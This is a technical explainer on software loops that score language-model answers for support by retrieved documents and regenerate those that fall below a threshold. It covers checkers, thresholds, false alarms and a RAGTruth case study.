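# Regenerating answers that fail a grounding check: thresholds, stricter prompts and false alarms

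## How a check-and-regenerate loop works

A check-and-regenerate loop is a safeguard for software that uses a large language model to answer questions from a set of documents. The software scores each draft answer on how well the documents support it. If the score falls below a set threshold, the software asks the model to answer again under stricter instructions before the user sees anything. Developers build these loops because language models add statements that the documents do not contain, and write them as fluently as the rest.

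### Why the right documents are not enough

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation. In its simplest form, the software uses the question as a search query, puts the documents it finds in front of the question, and has the model write the whole answer at once. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) call this single-time retrieval in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Tying an answer to supplied documents is called grounding.

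Nothing forces the model to use only those documents. Any word of its answer can come from the passages in the prompt or from what it learned in training. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual failures: the model omits key evidence, generalises too far from part of a passage, mixes retrieved text with remembered knowledge, or elaborates without support. The survey *SoK* (2026) adds problems that come with the search step: passages on the right topic that lack the needed fact, documents that conflict, and facts that models overlook in the middle of a long prompt. It cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval.

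*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often models answer from memory instead of from the passages they are given. The researchers took questions where the passages and the model's answer shared a value, typically a date, changed that value throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that repeats the original value must have remembered it, since no passage contains it any more. This happened in 1.2% of the decidable cases for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, in 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and in 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the remembered claims still carried a citation. These are small open models, and the rates depend on how far the planted date is from the real one (for Qwen2.5-14B, 8.5% at two to five years and 17.6% at more than a century). The exact figures will not apply to a current commercial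 system, though the mechanism probably does.

Commercial products do answer from memory. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked three of them 18 questions, three times each, after confirming that the document collection did not contain the answers, so the right response was to decline. Google's product, running Gemini 3 Flash, answered 53 times out of 54. OpenAI's, running GPT-5.4, answered 12 times, and CustomGPT.ai's, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 9 times. The three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, so the ranking deserves some caution. The Gemini result matters more here, because that system had instructions to keep to the documents and a phrase for declining. An instruction in the first prompt does not guarantee that a system will decline, which is the basic reason to check the answer afterwards.

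### Unsupported and false

A claim is unsupported if the supplied documents do not back it, and false if it does not match the facts. Suppose an online shop's help page gives buyers 30 days to return an opened blender. If that is still the shop's policy, an assistant that answers "you have 30 days" makes a claim that is supported and true. If the shop cut the period to 14 days last week and forgot to update the page, the same answer is supported but false. Now suppose the assistant adds that return postage is free. If this is correct but appears only on a page that the search did not fetch, the claim is unsupported but true. If the shop charges for return postage, the claim is unsupported and false.

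A grounding check compares the answer only with the documents, so it will pass the outdated 30-day claim and should flag the postage claim even if postage is free. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) acknowledge in *EVER* that the reference supporting a claim in their own checking system may itself be wrong. Finding a claim unsupported is also weaker evidence of an error than finding it contradicted. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from a short reference. Labellers would mark this answer as a hallucination if they were judging support, but not if they were judging factual correctness.

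True but unsupported claims are common. Do Rosario and colleagues found that 45 of the 74 answers the three products gave to questions outside their documents were factually correct. Those questions were about public facts, though, and a model is much less likely to state a small shop's returns policy correctly without a document that contains it.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) argues that a grounding check should flag even a true claim if the source doesn't support it. Its example is an assistant that names Shakespeare as the author of *Romeo and Juliet* when its only document mentions *Hamlet*. The reader can't verify the answer against the source, and answering from memory produces errors whenever the model's memory is wrong. However, in about a quarter of the records in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date planted in the source, added the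 true date from memory and objected that the source looked mistaken. A strict grounding check would flag the true date.

Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both failures. Below, the word means an answer with at least one unsupported claim, except where a study counts hallucinations differently.

### The steps

1. Retrieve passages for the question and have the model draft an answer from them.
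2. Compute a support score for the draft, usually a number from 0 to 1, where higher means better backed.
3. Compare the score with the threshold. If the score reaches it, deliver the draft and stop.
4. If the score falls short, send a stricter request: the same question and passages, with tighter limits on what the answer may contain.
5. Score the new draft in the same way.
6. Deliver the new draft if it reaches the threshold. Otherwise try again, if the design allows it, or fall back, for instance by declining to answer.

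The score may come from a second language model, a smaller model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, or plain word overlap. Barua and colleagues' system mostly follows this outline, retrying once and then giving a fixed refusal, but it tests each sentence separately and refuses at the outset if the search finds too little. *GSAR* (2026) sets two cut-offs, 0.80 for proceeding and 0.65 for regenerating, and allows at most two rounds of replanning.

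A customer asks the shop whether and how they can return an opened blender. The search returns two passages. One allows returns of opened appliances within 30 days with a receipt, and the other tells buyers to start a return from their account page. The first draft makes four claims: the 30 days, the receipt, the account page and free return postage. The check finds the first three in the passages but not the fourth, so the draft scores 3/4, or 0.75. This is below the shop's threshold of 0.80, so the software holds the draft back and sends the question and passages again, with an instruction to state only what the passages contain and a note that they do not mention free postage. The second draft keeps the three supported claims, scores 1.0 and goes to the customer.

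The customer waited longer for that answer and lost the remark about postage, which was either a false promise or a useful fact. Supported claims can also raise a draft's score enough for an unsupported one to pass. If the first draft had contained six supported claims besides the one about postage, it would have scored 6/7, about 0.86, and passed the check with the same fault.

The loop tries to save the good part of a draft that fails the first comparison, whereas a plain block would withhold the whole draft. On 200 questions about privacy policies, Barua and colleagues' system regenerated 60 times and accepted 59 of the second drafts. Acceptance means only that the new draft did better on the system's own check or refused cleanly, and overall answer accuracy on that set was 68.5%. The loop can still end in refusal, and the system refused nearly 19% of the questions it could have answered.

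Offline evaluation uses similar scores for a different purpose, which is to compare two versions of a system. A team runs them over saved answers, and nothing changes for the people who received those answers. The team can also use information that a live check lacks, such as the correct answers. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, sort detection methods by whether they need the correct answer, because that determines which can work immediately and which only after the fact. A live check runs while the customer is waiting, when only the question, the passages and the draft are available.

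### Where the idea came from

In February 2023, Peng, Galley and colleagues (2023) presented LLM-Augmenter in *Check Your Facts and Try Again*. The system retrieved evidence, had ChatGPT answer, checked the answer and sent back feedback until an answer passed. When word overlap between the answer and the evidence fell below a threshold, ChatGPT received the message "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." On customer-service dialogues, the overlap score rose from 34.07 without feedback to 37.41 with it. This is weak evidence of better grounding, because word overlap was used both to trigger the feedback and to measure the result, and the answers also grew by more than a third in length. In October, *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations* (2023) split the work between a detector, which marked sentences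 it judged ungrounded and gave reasons, and a second step that rewrote them. The second step did not recheck the detector's verdicts, so false alarms also led to rewrites.

Other systems intervened while the model was still writing, to keep one wrong sentence from leading to more. FLARE (Jiang and colleagues) drafted the next sentence, then searched again and rewrote it if the model had given any token a probability below the threshold. That trigger measures the model's confidence, not whether a source supports the sentence. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) used low confidence only to choose which phrases to check, then validated them by web search and repaired the sentence before the model went on. When GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) wrote short articles, this reduced the share of hallucinated sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%. EVER, which followed in November,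 checked the factual phrases in every new sentence and labelled each one true, false or lacking enough information. It corrected contradicted sentences, rewrote unverifiable ones and checked again. If a claim still had no backing, EVER attached a warning or declined to answer. On biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote with retrieval, Kang and colleagues report that EVER raised FActScore, an automatic estimate of the share of claims that are correct, from 92.7% to 95.8%.

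### Counting the check's mistakes

A check can wrongly flag a supported sentence or wrongly pass an unsupported one, and the two-by-two table below counts these errors separately. The counts are calculated from the percentages Varshney and colleagues published for their web-search check. They had GPT-3.5 write on 150 topics and judged the first five sentences on each by hand, 750 in all. "Unsupported" here covers sentences that the web contradicted and the few for which they found no evidence either way.

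| | Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Correct flag: 306 | False alarm: 189 |
| Passed | Miss: 50 | Correct pass: 205 |

A false alarm is a supported claim or answer that the check flags. At the shop, this might happen if the help page required "proof of purchase", the draft mentioned a receipt, and the check failed to match the two. A miss is an unsupported claim or answer that passes, such as a claim of free postage that passes because a passage mentions postage in another context. Supported and unsupported claims are not always easy to tell apart. Kang and colleagues had people review 300 phrases that EVER had labelled as lacking enough information. Of these, 15% had relevant evidence that needed a further step of inference, and 11% were plain misclassifications.

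Precision is the share of flags that are right (306 of 495, or 62%). Recall is the share of unsupported items that the check flags (306 of 356, or 86%). Lowering the threshold generally produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and raising it does the reverse. Varshney and colleagues accepted modest precision because their repair step fixed 57.6% of the correctly flagged sentences and introduced an error into only 3.06% of the false alarms. But that step used fresh search results, whereas a loop that resends the same passages gives the model no new evidence.

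The base rate is the share of items that are unsupported before any check, here 356 of 750, or 47%. For the same system, it can differ greatly depending on whether the items are individual claims or whole answers. If 5% of claims are unsupported and claims fail independently of one another, about 40% of ten-claim answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate of unsupported sentences. The check in the table flagged 86% of the unsupported sentences and 48% of the supported ones. Suppose a better model wrote only 50 unsupported sentences in every 1,000, and those two rates stayed the same. The check would catch 43 of the 50 and raise about 456 false alarms. The loop would regenerate about half of the model's sentences, and fewer than one in eleven of those would be unsupported.

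## Choosing the score that triggers regeneration

The loop regenerates the answers that need it only if its score is low for unsupported claims and high for supported ones. Developers mostly use either a support score, which compares the answer with the retrieved passages, or sample agreement, which compares it with other answers the same model gives to the same question. Sample agreement needs no passages, so it can be high for a claim that no passage supports.

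### Comparing claims with the source

To compute a support score, the software splits the draft into claims short enough to check one at a time. It then picks the most relevant passages for each claim, and a model estimates whether those passages support it.

One option is an entailment model, a fairly small network trained on pairs of texts. It takes the passage as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and typically outputs the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The probability of implication is the claim's support score.

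*RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents from private sources, shows the whole procedure. It drops transitional and stylistic sentences and has Mistral-7B-Instruct break the rest into single facts. It retrieves five passages for each fact, and an entailment model (DeBERTa-v3-large) labels the fact supported, unsupported or contradicted. The score for a section is

coverage = supported claims / all claims

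and the section passes at 0.8. Below that, the system turns the failed claims into new search queries and revises the section with the evidence it finds, for at most three rounds.

The other option is a prompted judge, a general language model that receives the passages, the claim and a question such as "Do the passages support this claim? Answer Yes or No." Before the judge writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software reads two of these probabilities and computes

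P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90. The score leaves out the other 0.20, which is spread over other words. If a provider does not expose these probabilities, the judge has to write out a verdict or a rating, which gives a coarser score.

Small entailment models have trouble when the evidence for a claim is spread over several passages. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, test the claim that CityA is the capital of CountryA. The premise "CityA is a capital city" gives a score of 0.030, and "CityA is a city of CountryA" gives 0.117. The two premises together give 0.632. Software that checks passages one at a time would raise a false alarm on a claim that the documents together support.

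A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with the claim. In the same paper, a contradicted claim scored 0.023 and an unrelated one 0.022. If the second request will treat a wrong claim differently from one the passages don't mention, the check needs a separate label for each, as in RH-RAG.

### Comparing answers with one another

Sample agreement rests on the idea that a model's answer stays stable when it has learned a fact and varies when it is guessing. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, has a model answer each question five times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the output vary from run to run. The software extracts the set of claims in each answer and compares all ten pairs of answers. For two answers with claim sets A and B,

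agreement(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of claims that appear in both answers, divided by the number of different claims in the two together. With five samples, the hallucination score is

score = 1 − (sum of the ten pairwise agreements) / 10

Low is good here, the reverse of a support score.

Suppose the online shop's assistant answers the question about the opened blender five times. Four answers include the 30 days, the receipt and the account page, and the fifth adds free return postage. Six pairs agree completely and four pairs share three claims out of four, so the average agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.75)/10 = 0.9 and the score is 0.1. If all five answers include the same four claims, the score falls to 0, even though no passage mentions free postage. The score also rises with harmless variation, such as when one answer leaves out the account page but every claim in every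 answer is supported.

Other versions compare the samples differently. SelfCheckGPT tests whether the extra samples support or contradict the main answer. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. All of these methods require several extra answers to every question.

The main weakness of this approach is errors that a model repeats across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that these errors stay as common or become more common as models grow, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. All four types of detector in the study struggled with repeated errors. This weakness probably matters more for today's large models than for the small ones in most detector studies. Different models often repeat different errors, though, so a second model can catch some of them.

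*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested whether detection scores follow correctness or consistency. The study gave 16 open models, none newer than Llama 3, multiple-choice questions without source documents, and varied the prompts, for instance by shuffling the options. It counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. It then compared the average detection scores of correct and incorrect answers, and those of consistent and inconsistent ones.

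Across the 12 combinations of four detection scores and three main benchmarks, the score differed significantly (at the 5% level) between correct and incorrect answers in 6, and between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, none of the four scores separated correct from incorrect answers. In one example, a medical question about a pregnant woman, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options.

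The test compares averages across models, so it does not measure how well a score sorts individual answers. All four scores measure the model's uncertainty, and Ganesh and colleagues point out that such methods cannot measure correctness without outside knowledge. The result is a good reason not to use sample agreement as a test of truth, but it isn't evidence against scores based on checking answers against a source.

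Detector studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models, using GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. On RAGTruth, a dataset where models write from supplied material, the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model scored between 0.61 and 0.71, depending on which model wrote the answers. Perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer, scored between 0.62 and 0.74 and did better for three of the four models. SelfCheckGPT's extra samples therefore gave little or no benefit on this task. Some detectors that read the model's internal states did better still, up to 0.84 for MIND with Qwen3-14B, but developers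 who reach a model through an outside service usually cannot see those states. None of the 16 detectors separately checks the answer against the passages, so the benchmark cannot be used to compare sample agreement with support scores.

Cherif's benchmark includes both families of score. The AUROC was 0.688 when the model rated its own claims, 0.638 for sample agreement, 0.584 for entailment and 0.510 for a judge. Support scores did poorly on this test, which used 600 answers to general-knowledge questions from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and counted wrong answers as hallucinations. An entailment model might do much better at checking a returns policy against a help page.

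Three of the six methods, including the judge and semantic entropy, gave slightly more suspicious scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. Cherif attributes the semantic entropy result to small models converging on common misconceptions when they are wrong and varying their phrasing when they are right. Cherif reversed the scores from these three methods before calculating the AUROCs above. Before setting any threshold, developers should check on a few dozen labelled answers that wrong answers tend to get more suspicious scores than correct ones.

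### Turning claim scores into a decision

Suppose nine of an answer's ten claims have support scores of 0.98 and the tenth, a promise of free postage, has 0.05. The average is (9 × 0.98 + 0.05)/10 = 0.887, which passes a threshold of 0.8. Coverage also passes, with nine of the ten claims supported, but the minimum of 0.05 fails. At RH-RAG's coverage threshold, a section of 20 claims can contain four unsupported ones and still pass.

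Unlike an average, the minimum also matches the rule that one unsupported claim makes an answer a hallucination. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) labels answers by this rule.

However, if the answer's score is the minimum of its claim scores, one wrongly flagged claim is enough to trigger regeneration. If the check wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will flag about 26% of fully supported ten-claim answers. An average would let most of these through. The minimum therefore needs a claim-level check with very few false alarms, or a lower threshold than an average would need.

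An average or a coverage figure depends on how the software splits an answer into claims, as well as on the checker. The first draft about the blender scored 3/4 because the 30 days and the receipt counted as separate claims. If the software had kept "within 30 days with a receipt" as one claim, the same draft would have scored 2/3. A developer who replaces the splitter should therefore test the threshold again.

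In a live loop, applying the threshold to each claim and keeping a list of those that fail usually works best. The second request can then include the unsupported claims, which can't be identified from an average of 0.887. Averages are more useful offline, for comparing two versions of a system over many answers.

### When a high score means little

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) compared five ways of searching on 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also judged them through the evaluation toolkit DeepEval. Faithfulness averaged between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, and 0.978 without any.

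This is because DeepEval's metric checks for claims that contradict the context, and no claim can contradict an empty context. The answers themselves were poor, averaging 0.287 for relevance to the question, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for answers written with passages.

The same problem can arise when the search does return passages. The shop's two passages don't mention postage, so a check for contradictions would pass the promise of free postage, while a check for support would fail it. This loop should use the check for support. Tools call both checks "faithfulness", so a developer has to find out which one a given tool computes.

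The software should handle some cases before scoring. If the search returns nothing, it should search again or decline to answer. A refusal contains no factual claims, so its coverage is 0/0, and the software needs a rule for it. Otherwise a sensible refusal may trigger a retry, or an evasive answer may get a perfect score.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

A prompted judge can change its verdict when the developer changes only the wording of the question. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took prompts for several kinds of evaluation and reworded each one four ways. Human reviewers mostly agreed that the versions asked for the same task. The researchers ran all the versions on five models and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

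When the prompt was repeated unchanged, the judges' ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.89. When it was reworded, kappa averaged 0.69 for rating how well an answer was grounded in its evidence, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Grounding was the most stable of the tasks, and kappa for judging whether an answer was correct averaged only 0.47. Human annotators given the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

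*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5-mini, a newer model, made 119 errors when judging a set of answers with one prompt, 117 of them in the same direction. With two other prompts, it made 56 and 53 errors on the same answers, split fairly evenly between the two directions. A developer who had tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the model was a poor judge.

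Asking the question in several wordings helped only slightly in Subasic and colleagues' study when every answer was scored. On Topical-Chat, a set of rated conversations, the best single wording had a correlation of 0.49 with human ratings. Using five wordings, and averaging their ratings where there was no majority, raised this to 0.51 but took five times as many calls. The correlation reached 0.62 when the researchers kept only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed, but a live loop can't leave out the difficult answers.

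Developers should use labelled answers to choose one wording for the judge's prompt, save it with the model version and the threshold, and retest all three whenever one changes. The judge should also run at a temperature near zero, because at 0.7, repeated runs of an identical prompt agreed with a kappa of only 0.39.

### Accuracy, size and speed

Yang and Huang (ACL 2026) built a small detector for answers whose evidence is spread across several passages. It cuts the passages into chunks, groups related chunks from different passages, and scores the answer against each group with a small entailment model. It then averages the scores, giving more relevant groups more weight. Removing the grouping step made the detector only 18 milliseconds faster and lowered accuracy on the hardest questions from 82.7% to 63.1%.

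The table gives their results on HotPotQA-Derived, a benchmark they made from questions that require facts from two documents. On average, half of the answers are hallucinated, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Checker | Parameters | Accuracy | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.06 billion | 52.9% | 25 ms |
| AlignScore-Large | 0.4 billion | 50.9% | 42 ms |
| Yang and Huang, small version | 0.5 billion | 82.4% | 85 ms |
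| MiniCheck-FT5 | about 1 billion | 80.6% | 165 ms |
| Yang and Huang, larger version | 1.5 billion | 85.6% | 165 ms |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 84.8% | 280 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | not disclosed | 81.2% | 520 ms |

The times are for an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, except for GPT-4o, which ran through OpenAI's service. The small version uses HHEM as its entailment model, so nearly all of its gain over HHEM alone comes from how it gathers evidence.

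The lead does not hold on HaluBench, a broader collection, where the small version got 70.1% right and GPT-4o got 87.9%. On RAGTruth, Yang and Huang report F1, which combines precision and recall. The small version scored 85.8% on question answering and 73.7% on summaries, but only 41.0% on texts written from structured data. Flagging every one of those texts would have scored about 78%, and only two detectors in the comparison, both fine-tuned by their developers on labelled examples, clearly beat that. A shop that keeps its prices and delivery times in tables should test this case separately.

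Artificial test sets also make detectors look better than they are. The wrong answers in HotPotQA-Derived are artificial, since DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to write them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on four benchmarks and found that they performed considerably worse on natural hallucinations than on HaluEval's artificial ones. It also found that, in contrast to earlier work, a carefully prompted judge often rivalled methods that learn from labelled examples. Better models and better prompts may both have contributed.

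Checkers gain little from growing beyond a few billion parameters. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 4 billion parameters to label claims as grounded or hallucinated and to justify each label from the document. On RAGTruth, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of grounded claims and the share of hallucinated claims labeled correctly) was 84.0%, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o and 86.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen3-4B, the model they started from, already reached 83.7%, so their training added almost nothing on this dataset, though it added about two points across all 11 datasets. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small general model, reached only 50.9%, which is close to guessing.

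*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a separate open model read the answer and detects hallucinations from that model's internal activations. Across seven such models, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest, the best AUROC on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837.

Published speeds depend on the length of the input. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a small model whose internal states serve as the detector averaged 49 milliseconds on a mixed set of inputs, and a competing detector averaged 37. On the longer inputs of the main evaluation, the small model was faster, at 60 milliseconds compared with 81. Developers should time a checker on passages as long as their own. They should also count the calls, because a checker that takes 25 milliseconds per claim takes 250 milliseconds for ten claims unless it handles them together. Still, when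 the loop has to write a second answer, the check is often a small part of the total delay.

### Matching the score to the system

A system that answers from retrieved passages should use a support score, since the loop is meant to ensure that the passages support the answer. A small entailment model that pools evidence across passages is a sensible first choice when traffic is heavy and answers are short and drawn from ordinary prose. Longer answers, or claims that take some inference to verify, justify a prompted judge or a dedicated checker of around 4 billion parameters. If possible, the judge or checker should be a different model from the one that writes the answers, so that the two are less likely to make the same errors. If the checker outputs reasons, as HalluGuard does, they can also be used in the second request.

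Sample agreement is mainly useful in systems with no documents to check against. If token probabilities are available, perplexity is worth trying first because it doesn't require generating extra answers. In a system with documents, disagreement between samples can be an additional warning, but high agreement should not override a low support score.

A threshold applies only to the checker it was chosen for. If the score measures coverage, 0.8 means that four in five claims are supported. If it comes from a judge, 0.8 means that "Yes" was four times as probable as "No". If it measures sample agreement, 0.8 is the average overlap between two answers. Yang and Huang chose a threshold of 0.4 for their detector, which would make no sense as a coverage target.

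Scores that look like probabilities may not be calibrated. With a calibrated score, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8, for example, are good. In Cherif's tests, between 39% and 69% of answers were wrong when sample agreement gave them a low hallucination score, between 0.05 and 0.20. The entailment method put 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0, whether the answer was right or wrong, so a threshold of 0.8 would have treated most answers alike.

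A threshold may not carry over to new questions either, even with the same checker. Cherif tuned thresholds on TruthfulQA, where the small models were wrong 93% of the time. Averaged over all six methods, F1 was 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on a set of school science questions where only 2.5% of answers were wrong.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good threshold either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The checker in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.881 against human labels, yet most of the claims it flagged at its threshold of 0.50 were supported.

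## A fixed threshold tested on human-labelled answers

The checker with the AUROC of 0.881 comes from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat published in August 2026. They fixed a threshold of 0.50 in advance, compared the checker's flags with human labels, and measured how the answers changed when software acted on the flags. The software repaired individual claims instead of regenerating whole answers, so the results are better evidence about checking than about regeneration.

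### The human labels

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers from six models from 2023, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Llama 2. All the models did the same 2,965 tasks. Some were everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages. Others asked for a summary of a news article or for data-to-text writing, the dataset's term for describing a restaurant or bar based on structured data and customer reviews.

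Two annotators compared every answer with its source and marked each stretch of unsupported words. A third person reviewed the answer if the two annotators' markings differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer had any unsupported words, and 78.8% of the time on which words were unsupported.

The annotators marked statements that the source did not support, including ones that might be true. By this standard, 43.1% of the answers contained a hallucination. The rate was 68.6% for data-to-text writing and about 30% for each of the other tasks. Across models, it ranged from about 14% for the two OpenAI models to 66% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

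### From 2,700 answers to 3,014 doubtful claims

Mulakkayala and colleagues worked with the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set, which their software processed in four steps.

1. A detector, Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training answers, read each answer with its source and gave a yes-or-no verdict. It flagged 916 answers.
2. A rule-based splitter cut the flagged answers into 7,926 claims.
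3. A verifier, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each claim with the source and gave it a support score based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".
4. The software kept every claim that scored 0.50 or more and sent the other 3,014 to be repaired.

At this threshold, a claim fails as soon as the verifier finds "No" more probable than "Yes".

The annotators had marked unsupported words in 740 of the 916 flagged answers, which gives the detector a precision of 80.8%. It missed another 203 answers with unsupported words, so its recall was 78.5%. The software left those 203 answers unchanged, along with 1,581 in which the annotators had found no unsupported words.

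### Why most of the flags were wrong

To test the verifier, the researchers matched its claims to the annotators' markings and counted a claim as unsupported if it overlapped any marked words. Of the 6,921 claims they could match, 1,206 were unsupported, a base rate of 17.4%. The table gives three of the thresholds they tried.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
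|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 | 254 | 46.4% | 78.9% |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 171 | 40.1% | 85.8% |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 108 | 33.1% | 91.0% |

At 0.50, the verifier caught most of the unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of its flags were right.

This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.881, which measures only how well the scores rank the claims. The verifier had nearly five supported claims to score for every unsupported one. It wrongly flagged 27.1% of the supported claims, and 27.1% of 5,715 is a larger number than 85.8% of 1,206. In general,

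precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

where the false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that the check flags. With these figures, precision is 0.149/(0.149 + 0.224), or 0.40. If half of the claims had been unsupported and the verifier's two rates had stayed the same, precision would have been 76%. The verifier scored only answers that the detector already considered suspicious, so a system that sent it every answer would probably have a lower base rate and more false alarms per correct flag.

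Statisticians disagree about whether this makes AUROC misleading. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that people easily misread the ROC curve, from which AUROC is calculated, when positives (the items to be found) are rare. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply that the curve describes the classifier, while precision also depends on the mix of items being classified. In their simulations, AUROC stayed the same when the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%.

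According to both papers, AUROC is a fair way to compare two checkers, but a developer who wants to know how many regenerations will be unnecessary needs the checker's precision at the live system's base rate.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much. The verifier scored 1,098 supported claims below 0.10, meaning it gave "No" more than nine times the probability of "Yes". Most flags were therefore false alarms even at 0.10, the lowest threshold tested. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 added 534 flags, of which 83 were correct, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 added another 731, of which 63 were correct. F1 was highest at 0.10, though the best threshold also depends on how serious misses and false alarms are.

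Other prompted judges have made the same kind of error on this material. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the answers with hallucinations, it found 97.9% of them, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged had any. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B, the same model as the verifier, to mark unsupported words in new answers to RAGTruth's tasks. The researchers checked a sample and found few clear misses. Most errors were false alarms, mainly in question answering and data-to-text writing.

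Some of the 1,549 false alarms may have been correct flags, because RAGTruth's annotators missed some unsupported text. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, had a language model audit the labels of 2,675 test answers, and two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,546 answers where it disagreed with the annotators. They found unsupported words in 676 answers that the annotators had left unmarked. One overlooked error was a statement that 100 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, when the source said that 100 people did, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. In a separate project, reviewers relabelled 408 of the answers and raised the number of marked stretches of text from 86 to 865.

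These new labels may themselves be too strict, because Yu and colleagues mostly reviewed cases that a model had picked out. Still, the correction could be large. If a third of the 1,549 false alarms were actually unsupported claims, the verifier's precision at a threshold of 0.50 would be 60%.

### One threshold, different tasks

The same threshold flagged a larger share of claims in some tasks than in others. In question answering, 49.6% of the claims scored below 0.50, compared with 34.3% in summarisation. The median score was 0.562 for question answering and 0.971 for summarisation.

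Most of the scores were near 0 or 1, so a small change to the threshold would have affected few decisions, even though the median score for question-answering claims was close to it. Of those claims, 49.6% scored below 0.50 and half scored below 0.562, so almost none lay in between. Across all tasks, a threshold of 0.60 produced only 204 more flags than one of 0.40.

Mulakkayala and colleagues report precision only for all tasks together, so the gap could mean either that the question-answering claims were more often unsupported or that the verifier raised more false alarms on them. The second explanation is plausible because hallucination rates in RAGTruth as a whole are almost the same for the two tasks, and the *LEMON* researchers saw the same model over-flag in question answering. Either way, if the online shop's assistant also summarised product reviews, one threshold might send back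 far more of its answers than of its summaries. Mulakkayala and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each task but did not test this.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

The software then applied three repairs to separate copies of the 916 answers. The first deleted every claim that scored below the threshold. The second replaced each of these claims with the most similar piece of source text, or deleted it if the replacement failed a check. The third had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the claim, tried source text if the rewrite failed, and deleted the claim if that failed too. The check rejected any new text containing a number, date or name that was not in the source, and the edited text also had to pass the verifier.

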